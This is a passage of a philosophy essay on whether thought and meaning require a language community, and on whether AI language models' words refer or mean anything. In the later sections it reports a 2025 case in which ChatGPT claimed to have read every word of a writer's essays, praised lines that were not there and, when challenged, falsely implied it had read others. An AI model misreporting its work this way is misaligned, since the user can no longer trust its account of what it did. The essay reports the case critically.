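Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact about her, but does not conclude that nobody ever means anything. He asks instead when people are justified in saying that someone means plus, and why they say it. They are justified when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases. They say it because they need to know whom they can deal with. A customer who asks for five apples wants a grocer who counts the same way. The community also makes it possible to call an answer mistaken, because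 the woman's neighbours can reject one she feels sure of, while Crusoe has only his own confidence to go on.

Even if this solution works, it supports a weaker claim than the community requirement. Kripke allowed that Crusoe might follow rules, but held that when we say he does, we are "taking him into our community" and judging him by our standards. We can do that even if Crusoe has never met anybody.

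### Does it help to have neighbours?

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, argued that a community can answer the sceptic no better than an individual can. Its members have also done only finitely many sums, and they will all die before they reach the very long numbers. Their dispositions therefore fit a bent rule, one that departs from addition only for those numbers, as well as an individual's do. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the stages of one person's life. If the sceptic can ask what makes a person's use of "plus" today faithful to her use yesterday, he can also ask what makes her use the same as her neighbour's.

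Agreement among speakers does not by itself make an answer correct in arithmetic. If everyone else began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who still said 125 would be right. Blackburn imagines a case where agreement does decide who is right, an orchestra with no score, in which a player who hits a C sharp while the others play a C major chord is wrong simply because she clashes with them. A more modest view is that the members of a community just do treat one another as following the same rule. It is unclear why this would require other people, since Crusoe can treat his earlier self as following the same rule.

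Blackburn also discusses an example from Michael Dummett, in which a Rubik's cube washes up on Crusoe's island. Crusoe learns to solve it at will, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. We would naturally say that he follows a method. Kripke would reply that we are applying our own standards to him. Blackburn answers that we also use our own concepts when we say there is a tree on the island, but the tree does not depend on us.

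The cube gives Crusoe a check on his judgement that the man with the diary lacks. If he makes a wrong turn, the colours on the faces fail to match, however sure he felt. A sceptic could still ask what makes matching colours his aim, but could ask the same about anyone else with a cube.

Other critics think that Kripke misread Wittgenstein. Baker and Hacker (2001), in *On Misunderstanding Wittgenstein*, examined the preparatory notebooks and found Kripke's interpretation very far from anything Wittgenstein intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, they had already argued in 1984 that a practice requires regular action on many occasions, but that nothing in Wittgenstein's discussion requires many agents. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein on Meaning*, agreed that Wittgenstein raised the paradox to dispel the misunderstanding that to understand a word is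 to interpret it. On McGinn's reading, understanding is an ability to use signs, and a single person can have such an ability.

The community solution faces a further difficulty because it depends on a rule about when to say that someone means plus. People have applied that rule only finitely many times too, so the sceptic can also question which rule they were following. Paul Boghossian and others have concluded that nobody can coherently deny all facts about meaning while relying on rules for talking about meaning.

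Kripke has defenders, including Kusch, who answers the main objections in a book and holds that none is decisive. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Arif Ahmed has recently interpreted the sceptical solution without appealing to a community.

Blackburn suggests an answer that is meant to work for one person, which is that a finite thing can have a disposition with no limits. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the woman would reach the right answer to an enormous sum if she kept repeating the steps she uses for small ones. Boghossian replies that the glass wouldn't have to change to be on Alpha Centauri, but the woman would need a brain the size of the universe to do the sum. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at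 chess, but nobody would say she has that ability now.

So the puzzle about what makes her mean plus may still be unsolved. But if we haven't solved it for one person, we haven't solved it for a million people either, so it gives no reason to think that Crusoe is worse off than the rest of us.

### Two people and a lion

Donald Davidson defended the community requirement without relying on Kripke's solution, which he thought inadequate. When a pupil's answer differs from the teacher's, the pupil may have misapplied the teacher's concept or correctly applied a different one, and the disagreement doesn't show which.

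Davidson's argument, developed over several essays in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), starts from a demanding idea of what a thought is. An earthworm that eats poison has made no mistake from its own point of view, because it has only responded to a stimulus. A man who believes there is a dragon in the closet is surprised when he opens the door and finds none. He knew that things might not be as he believed. Davidson reserves the words "concept" and "belief" for creatures that understand that a belief can be false.

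Davidson then asks why a belief about a lion is about the lion, when the light the lion reflects and the resulting nerve activity also help cause the belief. Burge had proposed that a perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes beliefs of that sort. Davidson objects that certain patterns of light and nerve activity are equally normal causes. Lions seem the obvious choice to us because we have a concept of lions and no single concept for all those patterns, but anyone explaining where concepts come from can't take the concept of a lion for granted.

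A second person narrows down which cause a thought could be about. Suppose two people see a lion, and each hides behind a tree in view of the other. Different light reaches their eyes and different nerves fire, but the lion is the nearest cause their reactions share, where the two lines of causation meet. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation.

It also gives each of them something to check his own reactions against. Suppose that on another day the light is poor, and one of them reacts to an animal as he usually does to a gazelle, while the other hides from it. Davidson thinks the idea of error can arise only in circumstances like these, but he does not think they are enough to produce it. A thinker also needs a network of related concepts, and Davidson holds that these depend on language.

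The first part of the argument seems to overlook what one creature can do alone. Crusoe can see a lion, hear it roar and walk round it to look from the other side. The causal chains through his eyes and ears also meet at the lion. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* sets out the reasoning Davidson relies on: if something in a thinker's dealings with the world must settle what a thought is about, and nothing in a solitary thinker's dealings does so, then the solitary thinker has no thoughts. Crusoe's two senses give a reason to doubt the second condition. Adding a second person doesn't remove every ambiguity either, because the near side of the lion may be a common cause of what both people perceive, as the whole animal is.

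Critics have also complained that the account is circular. The second man's behaviour can correct the first man only if the first takes it as a response to the same animal. But then he is already thinking about the animal and the other man. If he doesn't take it that way, he is only reacting to another stimulus, like a deer that runs because another deer has run.

Davidson can reply that he was stating a condition for thought, not claiming to build thought from something simpler. On his view, beliefs about oneself, other people and the world arrive together and depend on one another. This avoids the circle, but he still has to show that only another person could supply the idea of error. He denies that Crusoe could get it from surprise, arguing that only a creature with the idea of truth can be surprised. The same seems true of the man who failed to hide. His neighbour's behaviour can't show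 him that he was wrong unless he already has some idea of being wrong.

Lynch reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Triangular Normativity*, claiming that neither triangulation nor any account like it can explain why beliefs can be correct or incorrect. Davidson's argument is probably best read as a good description of how people come to share concepts, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to have them.

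### What Davidson asked of a machine

In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", Davidson applied these ideas to the typed conversation. He accepted that the judge has only outward evidence, but complained that the judge gets too little of it. Even if the machine gives sensible answers in perfect English, a programmer who understood English may have supplied all the links between words and things, leaving the machine with only links between words. In that case the machine doesn't mean anything by the words on the screen, even though they have a meaning.

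Davidson proposed changing the test in stages. The judge should ask whether the machine thinks, instead of comparing it with a person. The judge should also be able to see the machine and watch how its words depend on objects and events that both can observe. So far this resembles Harnad's Total Turing Test. He then added a requirement about the machine's past. Someone might fit a computer with a camera and a program so that it produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks by. If it has never had anything to do with dogs before, Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything by the sentence. Judges assume that a person who talks about dogs has learned the word in the usual way. They can't assume this about a machine, so they have to watch it long enough to see some of its history.

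Davidson didn't think it mattered what a thinker was made of or where it came from. If his best friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, or to contain silicon, he would still regard the friend as a thinker. But two creatures can triangulate only if they group things in much the same way, so a machine could triangulate with people only if it resembled them in what it notices and how it reacts.

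These conditions don't support Schweizer's proposal. Davidson wanted a machine that humans could interpret, with a history of dealing with things in a world it shares with them. A robot could acquire that history in a human kitchen, and it would not matter whether a population of such robots could have developed a language by themselves.

### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argued that the social element of thought lies in giving reasons. He contrasted a person who says "That's red" with a parrot that makes the same sounds whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it does not grasp that a red thing is coloured and not green. For Brandom, having a concept means knowing how to use such connections.

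He described conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Suppose Ana says over lunch, "This burger is vegan." She has committed herself to the claim that it contains no cheese, whether or not she has thought about cheese. She is entitled to her claim if she can give a good reason for it, such as the label on the packet. Ben can see a slice of cheddar under the lettuce. He keeps track of Ana's commitments and notes that she is committed to something he rejects. Ana keeps a similar score for Ben.

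Brandom thinks that the content of what Ana says consists in its role in this activity, and that the activity needs at least two people. If Ana alone could decide what she had committed herself to, she could drop any commitment as soon as it became awkward, so it would not bind her. This is a version of Wittgenstein's worry about the diary. But Brandom avoids the trouble with the orchestra because he gives the majority no special authority. If everyone at the table thinks the burger is vegan but there is cheese in it, they are all wrong.

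Crusoe is a difficulty for Brandom's account too. On Monday he judges that he has enough water for three days, and on Tuesday he finds the barrel empty. He can hold his Monday self to that judgement, ask what reason he had for it, and measure more carefully next time. Brandom's defenders may answer that Crusoe could simply excuse his own mistake, but two people could also agree to excuse each other's, and the barrel would still be empty. Brandom's account of arguments between people is convincing, but he needs a further reason why the two points of view in the scorekeeping can't belong to one person at different times.

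In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Reza Negarestani applies this tradition to machines. He imagines a simple automaton and asks what it would need, stage by stage, to become a general intelligence. Sensing and acting would take it only part of the way. To form and revise judgements, it would have to use a language with other agents, and he concludes that an artificial mind could arise only among other minds. On this view, a very capable system built alone and kept from all conversation would not be a mind.

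His conclusion has the same weakness as Brandom's argument, because it holds only if a single agent could not be its own critic. It also leaves open who the other minds would be. People can hold a machine to what it has said, and a machine can ask them for their reasons, so the scorekeepers need not all be of one kind.

### People, infants and animals without language

None of these arguments draws on experiments. Many creatures seem to think without language, and some people lose most of their language through brain damage, a condition called aphasia. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review severe cases that affected both words and grammar. Researchers tested these patients' language carefully to make sure they had not just lost the ability to hear or to move their mouths. Some of the patients could still do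 mathematics, reason about causes, solve logical problems, find their way around and work out what another person believed.

In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with large areas of damage on the left side of the brain and severe difficulties with grammar. All three could still calculate and solve problems with brackets, where the answer depends on the order of the operations. They could still follow structure in arithmetic, though they no longer could in sentences.

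Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers find the areas of each person's brain that respond more to language than to a similar control, such as a list of invented words, and then scan the person doing other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas respond little during arithmetic, logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. Conversely, some people with brain damage reason poorly although their language is intact.

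Watumull replied in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. If so, language is more important to thinking, but this hardly supports the claim that thinking requires a community, since Crusoe can talk to himself.

Infants reason before they can say much. In an experiment that Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues published in 2018, infants aged 12 and 19 months watched two objects with identical tops, such as a snake and a ball, go behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them so that only the top showed. The snake then came out from behind the screen, which meant the ball had to be in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold a snake than when it held the ball. They seem to have reasoned that the object in the cup was either the snake or the ball, and that since it wasn't the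 snake, it must be the ball.

Fedorenko and colleagues also cite evidence of inference and problem-solving in apes, crows, elephants and octopuses. A 2016 experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues bears more directly on Davidson, because it tested whether apes could anticipate someone's mistake. Apes watched films in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The costumed figure left while the man was away. When he returned, the apes tended to look towards the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the figure. They may have understood that he had a false belief, or they may have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them.

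The patients show that an adult can think without using language at the time. They don't refute the community requirement, because they had all once shared a language with other people. Infants and animals are a more serious problem for it, because they have parents and companions but have not learned a language. If feeding a baby or giving an alarm call counts as a shared practice, infants and animals meet the requirement, but so does almost every creature that anyone would credit with thought. If the shared practice must be a language, and "thought" means knowing things and drawing inferences from them, the requirement is false.

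Davidson and Brandom would reject that meaning of "thought". They can say that the infants reacted to an unusual event without holding a belief they knew could be false. This leaves the narrower claim that conceptual or propositional thought, whose content can be true or false and which the thinker can recognise as mistaken, requires other speakers.

Harnad makes a similar distinction in *Propositionality*. He recounts a story from the ethologist Vilmos Csányi, whose dog Bukfenc came upstairs during a neighbour's visit, barked at the neighbour and led him down to the gate, where the neighbour's own dog had disappeared. Harnad accepts that Bukfenc knew something and wanted the man to know it, but denies that the dog thought "your dog has gone". He says people attribute such sentences to animals because human brains can hardly help describing things in sentences. He argues that a creature that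 could really think one proposition could recombine its parts and think any other.

That seems too strict, since a creature might be able to combine a few ideas about food and places and nothing else. But even if he is right, propositional thought need not come from a community. Harnad attributes it to changes in the human brain about 300,000 years ago, and thinks that a normal baby needs very little help to develop it. So someone can hold that no dog or ape thinks in propositions and still accept that Crusoe does.

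People with aphasia who can barely understand a sentence can still reason scientifically and work out what someone else believes, which looks like propositional thought on any reasonable definition. If they needed other speakers to think this way, it was while they were learning to do it. There is some evidence that words help at that stage. For example, teaching a child or an ape a word or symbol for "same" can help them solve problems about relations between things. But children's brains already separate language from reasoning by about the age of four, and deaf children who have had almost no language can still learn mathematics. All of these learners had contact with others, so this evidence can't settle whether a person could acquire concepts alone.

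## Whether a machine can join a human language community

A machine that people build is never in Crusoe's position, because its designers and users already speak a language. Even if thinking requires other speakers, the machine has them. It is less clear what the machine would have to do to count as a speaker itself.

Schweizer sets two conditions for a robot's words to refer. The robot must have a history of causal contact with things in the world, and it must have learned its language by taking part in the life of a community.

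Schweizer illustrates the first condition with an imagined robot fresh off the assembly line. Engineers have installed software that gives it fluent English, and it could already pass the Total Turing Test. Most English speakers have years of experience drinking water, washing and swimming, and their word "water" refers to the liquid that caused those experiences. The robot has never touched water, so it can't mean "the same liquid as the stuff I've dealt with". He thinks the robot's words are no closer to referring to anything than those of a computer that only exchanges typed messages.

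The second condition matters for things a speaker has never encountered. Schweizer has never been to Madagascar or met Newton, and he can talk about them only through his community's use of the names. He argues that a robot whose English was installed as a program has not joined that community, so it cannot rely on the community's experts or history.

Davidson reached a similar verdict about a biological creature. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him as he stands nearby and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the word "house" and has no thoughts at all, because he did not learn the word from houses or from anyone who used it.

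This is hard to accept, because if Swampman goes to the kitchen and makes a hamburger, the natural explanation is that he wanted one. But even someone who agrees with Davidson need not say the same about the robot. Swampman resembles an English speaker by coincidence, while English-speaking engineers built the robot so that its use of "water" would fit water. They might also have copied its software from an older robot that had worked in a kitchen for ten years. Anyone who insists on a history would then have to say whether the new robot inherits the older one's.

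Schweizer thinks the robot's condition can change. Once it has been washing dishes for a while, it will have its own history with water. He adds that engineers might find it impossible to build such a robot without first training it in the real world. He compares the robot to people from Earth who crash on Twin Earth. After they have lived there for some time, their word "water" plausibly comes to refer to XYZ. A robot might likewise become a "card carrying member" of the English-speaking community. He insists only that passing the test does not guarantee that it has.

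His two conditions therefore don't exclude all machines, but they do seem to exclude any machine that has only dealt with text, as most language models had at first. Developers train such a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of human writing. The model never touches water itself, although the people who wrote the text did.

### Ants, a student and a language model

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a picnic where some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have not said anything about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

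Luke may have read only one sentence about Peano, the false one he is repeating. He could not recognise Peano, and his one substantial belief about him fits Gödel instead. Yet he still says something about Peano, so knowledge or experience of the man cannot be what separates Luke from the ants. Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano, as in Kripke's chains.

A language model could train on the same sentence and then produce it. Sceptics argue that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that a symbol's shape does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history, since the people who wrote them used "Peano" to refer to Peano. This history can determine what the word refers to even if the model, like Luke, has no access to it. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its word refers to Peano.

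They do not claim to have shown that a model belongs to a human language community, but they point out that models converse in ordinary ways. If members must also draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", models should be able to learn these, since they learn connections between words. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite reference. If half its text came from the town where a fish patty counts as a hamburger and half from the town where it doesn't, there may be no fact about whether its word "hamburger" covers fish.

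Luke's example shows how easily a member of a community can pick up a new name, but not how anyone becomes a member, because Luke had spent his life among English speakers before he read about Peano. In a related example from Schweizer, a French student who learns English in Paris can understand it without visiting England because she translates it into French, which already connects her to the world. He thinks someone can learn a language from its symbols alone only if they already have another language that refers to things. A language model has no such first language.

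Ostertag (2025) raises two other objections in *Language Models and Externalism*. One is that Kripke also required each speaker to intend to keep the name's reference, so history alone is not enough. If a model has no intentions, the chain ends at its training text.

The other objection is that a word's history leaves too many candidates for what the word refers to. History does explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not XYZ, because only H2O was there when people learned and used the word. But every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so both substances appear in the word's history, and that history alone does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

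Ostertag disputes the answer that we defer to chemists, who use "water" for pure H2O and never for pure oxygen, because chemists also ask for water when they want a drink, and the water in the glass is not pure. Even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on the work. An ordinary warm water bath will do for many reactions, but not for an experiment sensitive to different isotopes. We would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and it is hard to see how we could do that without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to avoid requiring.

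The oxygen problem is real, but it concerns how the word "water" first came to refer to water. People must have solved it somehow, since their word does refer to water. The word also refers to H2O in a photocopy of a chemistry textbook, although the photocopier did nothing to rule out oxygen. If a model can inherit the reference of human words, it does not need to solve the problem again. Ostertag's point about intentions is therefore more serious, because it casts doubt on whether a model can inherit reference.

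### Doing without the intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch asks what the intention to conform that Kripke requires of speakers is supposed to achieve. He distinguishes between picking up a name and using it later. People use familiar names automatically, without forming an intention to conform each time they say "Obama". After they have learned the name, it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. When they first learn it, however, something has to connect their future use to other people's past use. An intention makes this connection in humans, and Koch argues that a language model's design can make it too, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

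*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts that the names in ChatGPT's output refer but denies that training extends Kripke's chains. On this view, the training texts serve only as data about which words tend to follow which. A researcher who counted how often "and" occurs in Kant would likewise not be relying on what Kant meant. The names refer because the designers intended the program to answer people's questions truthfully. Similarly, when a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel" at an address shared by a father and son of that name, the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. A "swamp" language model that came about by accident, without learning from human writing, would not produce truths.

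The comparison with counting "and" understates what the data contain. The name "Peano" often occurs near "axioms" because Peano proposed some famous axioms and people wrote about them. The article also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which repeat published accounts and don't come from observing its own processing.

The appeal to designers has another problem. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) contrasts chatbots with older programs that turn weather data into written forecasts. The engineers of those programs decided which words would express which data. Nobody decides in advance what "that" will refer to in a chatbot's reply, and the designers' wish for true answers seems too general to determine what it refers to.

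Jessica Pepp has proposed a more austere account, on which a name can refer even if whatever produces it has no intentions. Her critics discuss it together with a view that compares language models to copying devices. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) developed this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that the models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference because it depends on what the biographer wrote. By their definition, only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference.

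Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces new sentences. To explain how a new sentence can have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. The first copies single words at random from its texts. Each word still refers, but if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the word order would be an accident, and they judge that the whole would not be a meaningful sentence. The second takes a sentence and replaces the names in it with others. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has thought it before. This program reliably preserves the original sentence's grammar. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models also preserve such higher-level features, in a much more complex way.

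Newly coined names are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose someone asks a model to invent and name a sandwich. The model describes one with rye bread and beetroot and calls it the Marlow melt. It later outputs "The Marlow melt needs more salt." The name seems to refer to that sandwich, but nobody in the training text used it that way, so there is no original reference to copy.

Lederman and Mahowald think the library view could handle such cases only by becoming very complicated, and that the explanation would be simpler if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind. According to interpretationism, a view they associate with Davidson and Dennett, a system has these states if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They conclude that new names are evidence that language models have such states for anyone who gives interpretationism some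 credence.

The sandwich case seems to be modest evidence, because the person who asked for the name can adopt it, and their use would then be enough to establish what it refers to. Similarly, parents who draw a baby's name out of a hat don't think the hat intended anything. This explanation would be harder to apply to a name that programs coined and used only among themselves.

### Do the words need a mind behind them?

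Philosophers often ask whether anything inside a language model could be about the world. The models represent words as vectors, or long lists of numbers, which they adjust by comparing words with other words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting these vectors to things in the world.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, sets out Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution, which has two requirements. The system's internal state must be causally linked to what it represents, and the system must have acquired a function that concerns the world. A link through text can meet the first requirement, since we too are connected to Aristotle only through what other people said and wrote. Predicting text does not seem to meet the second, because the task concerns only words. But developers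 also train models on human feedback, and if people reward true answers, the model may acquire the function of describing the world accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model may also acquire a function that concerns the world when it learns a task from examples in its instructions, or the rules of noughts and crosses from records of games.

Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when models were already impressive without it. This is not a strong objection, since a naming ceremony may take only a minute and still give something its name. Developers have also come to rely much more on rewarding models for results, such as writing a program that runs correctly. But a reward for working code may not be able to connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers.

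Grindrod distinguishes mental intentionality, the way a mental state is about something, from linguistic intentionality, the way words in use are about something. A language model might lack the first and still use words meaningfully, because ordinary speakers also rely on a language that existed before them.

Grindrod adapts an account of names by the philosopher Gareth Evans. Producers of a naming practice deal with the thing named and can add what they learn about it, while consumers use the name and the information that comes with it. We are all now consumers of the name "Aristotle". Language models are only consumers, so they depend on human producers, but consumers still use the name in the full sense. Evans himself thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to determine which of two people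 with the same name is meant. He suggests that the rest of the conversation, including what comes later, might determine this.

He also draws on Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains a word's meaning by its lineage. People keep reproducing a word because it is useful to both speaker and hearer. A language model has learned from a long record of such uses, and they help explain why it produces the word, though they don't explain the ants' trail.

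Emma Borg has similarly suggested that speakers' intentions may have been necessary to establish a convention, but that it does not follow that everyone who later uses the word must have such an intention. She considers whether language models' words could have standard content through deference to human speakers. She calls this "type-level" content. Here "type" means a type of expression, such as the word "hamburger" as opposed to one occasion of its use, though readers of Schweizer could easily take it to mean a type of mind.

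### The case that the output means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions matter whenever someone uses a word, even long after its convention is established. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most of us would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

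They extend the argument to words such as "she" and "tall", and then to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language is in use. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can also mean part of a car in British English.

The required intentions can be unconscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and one of them leads her to say "bat". If someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the places and the trains between them. A language model instead calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when it prints "bat", there is no fact about which kind of bat it means.

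Readers then supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the output as if a competent speaker had produced it, as someone might do with the ants' trail. This can still be a good way to learn. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers "yes, a bat", the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because the answer is relevant and true only on that reading.

Part of this argument rests on a mistake about the technology. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, but that is true only of the vector the model starts with. As Grindrod explains, the model then repeatedly adjusts this vector based on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. The model therefore has different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these affect what it writes next.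 Such a difference is at least part of what distinguishes Sita's two concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these states only track other words. They point out that if people had used English words in the same patterns but with very different meanings, the model would have been the same. This is probably true, but Oscar and his double on Twin Earth are also internally alike, and externalists don't conclude that the word "water" refers to nothing when either of them uses it.

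Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice between three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots produce meaningful language.
2. Language is meaningful only if the producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and defend a "whole hog" view, on which ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent that can believe and desire things.

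Their evidence comes from human speech. A tennis player who wants to say "racket" may say "bat" by mistake. She did not intend to say "bat", but the word still has its usual meaning. Similarly, a doctor who means to remind his child about a school test may accidentally send "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then tests the patient. The nurse has misunderstood what the doctor had in mind, but the sentence does have the meaning she took from it.

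On their account, which word a person produces depends on which item in the person's mental dictionary leads to the sound, and on the history connecting that item to the word's coining. They argue that training can give a language model something that plays the same role.

The slips show that a word can keep its meaning when the speaker did not intend to say it. But the tennis player and the doctor have many other intentions, so their slips don't show that words could mean something if their producer never intended anything. To support that claim, Stone and Stojnić have to rely on their account of how words are produced.

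They also argue from the way people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her it was reading every word, and praised lines that were not in her essay. We can call its replies false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the replies are false on the interpretation readers naturally give them. But Guinzburg did not invent that interpretation, and any English speaker would have given the same one. It seems simpler to say that the sentences mean what English speakers take them to mean.

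Names are the easiest case for this conclusion. In what they call an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to language in general. Their caution is reasonable, because we can trace "Peano" back to a man, but it is much less clear what we would find for "although" or "unfair". This limits what a history of reference can explain, but it gives no particular reason to think that such words lose their meaning when a model prints them.

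### Growing up in a language and giving reasons

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that only a being that has lived among the speakers of a language, and absorbed its use from them, can fully master it. Usage keeps changing, and much of what speakers know about it never appears in writing.

Collins thinks a speaker can belong to a language community without doing everything its other members do. He spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their research himself. In a 2006 test, physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a specialist's and could not tell which were the specialist's. By this standard, a machine would need time among human speakers more than it would need the physical ability to do what they do.

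His claim has held up poorly as a prediction about conversation. The language models in Jones and Bergen's experiment passed for human after 15 minutes, and the Finnish judges got no clear advantage from their everyday speech. The claim has more force when applied to membership in a language community. Someone who moves to a new town and calls a fish patty a hamburger will hear a few corrections and adopt the local usage. A chatbot may accept the same correction but lose it by the next conversation. Koch notes that most current models do not add what users type to their training data, so a name that a model picks up from a user works only in that chat. Systems that store notes between conversations partly close this gap.

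A machine's history matters less to inferentialists, who explain a word's meaning by its role in reasoning. Ryan Simonelli has argued along these lines that a language model could understand concepts without being conscious. If having the concept of a hamburger is knowing what follows from calling something a hamburger, a machine could have the concept without ever having tasted one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of inferences is not enough to give words their meaning. An electrical circuit can be wired so that a light comes on only when two switches are both on. The circuit has the structure of the word "and", but it does not say anything. This is a good objection to the idea that structure alone is enough, but Brandom has an answer, because on his view a speaker also takes on commitments that other people can challenge.

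Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT in this way, objecting that it had invented the lines. It eventually admitted that it had been unable to open one of her essays, but falsely implied that it had read others. It withdrew a claim when challenged, as a speaker should, but was careless about what it claimed instead. Brandom could still count it as a player, though a bad one. It is harder to say whether the commitments belong to the chatbot, since little may hold it to them after the conversation ends.

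### What the words mean and what the machine believes

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish whether a speaker's words refer to something, whether the speaker means what the words say, and whether the speaker believes it. Even in people, these do not always occur together. Suppose a tourist reads a sentence aloud from a phrasebook, believing it is a greeting, but it says that the hamburger is burned. Her words refer to a hamburger, though she does not mean anything about one. The waiter replies that the hamburger is fresh, knowing that it is not. He means what his words say but does not believe it.

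There is a good case that many of the words language models produce refer to things. The words come from human use through a process that reliably preserves much of that use. The best reason to deny that they refer is a requirement about the speaker's intentions, which even human slips of the tongue do not meet. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Stone and Stojnić all limit their main conclusions to the words, leaving open whether the model itself refers to or means anything.

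To mean something by its words, a model would have to use them to make a point of its own, or at least to take on a commitment that it can keep or break. Tracing the history of the words is not enough to show this, since the tourist's words have the right kind of history too. Newly coined names and answers to challenges are some evidence that a model does this, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether interpretationism or Brandom's account is right.

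Belief requires even more. A machine that believes the hamburger is burned should be able to print that sentence when asked, draw conclusions from the belief, and act on it when it wants to serve a good lunch. Schweizer needs to establish that a machine can have such beliefs, because he wants to explain what it does by its beliefs and desires. Neither the argument about Peano nor the photocopier example is enough to establish this.

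A robot that had worked in a café for years could give much better evidence. It might see smoke, take the burger off the grill and tell the cook why. If the cook explained that people in this town don't call a fish patty a hamburger, it might remember the correction and serve beef to the next customer who ordered a hamburger. Its beliefs about hamburgers would then depend on the town's usage, as any newcomer's would.

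## The argument from individual minds to the kind of mind

Schweizer could accept all of this about the café robot and still deny that its mind matched ours. The robot would have beliefs about hamburgers, but their content would depend on a language that people made. He takes social externalism to show that human mentality belongs first to the human kind of mind and only then to individual people. If he is right, one robot's success can't settle whether its kind of mind equals ours.

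### From one speaker to the whole kind

His argument has five steps:

1. What a person believes and wants depends partly on a sociolinguistic medium that extends far beyond that person.
2. No individual made this medium. The human cognitive type did.
3. So the human type, and not any single person, sustains human mentality.
4. A robot that has learned English depends on a medium that a different type made.
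5. So the robot can have a mind on a par with ours only if its own type is able to create and sustain such a medium.

Step 1 applies Burge's conclusion about the patient with arthritis to beliefs and desires in general. To support step 2, Schweizer traces human languages back to creatures that had none. They had only their ordinary surroundings to respond to, and over a very long time they built up a system of communication together. A type is a category and can't build anything, so "the human cognitive type" must be shorthand for a great many people with the same kind of mind.

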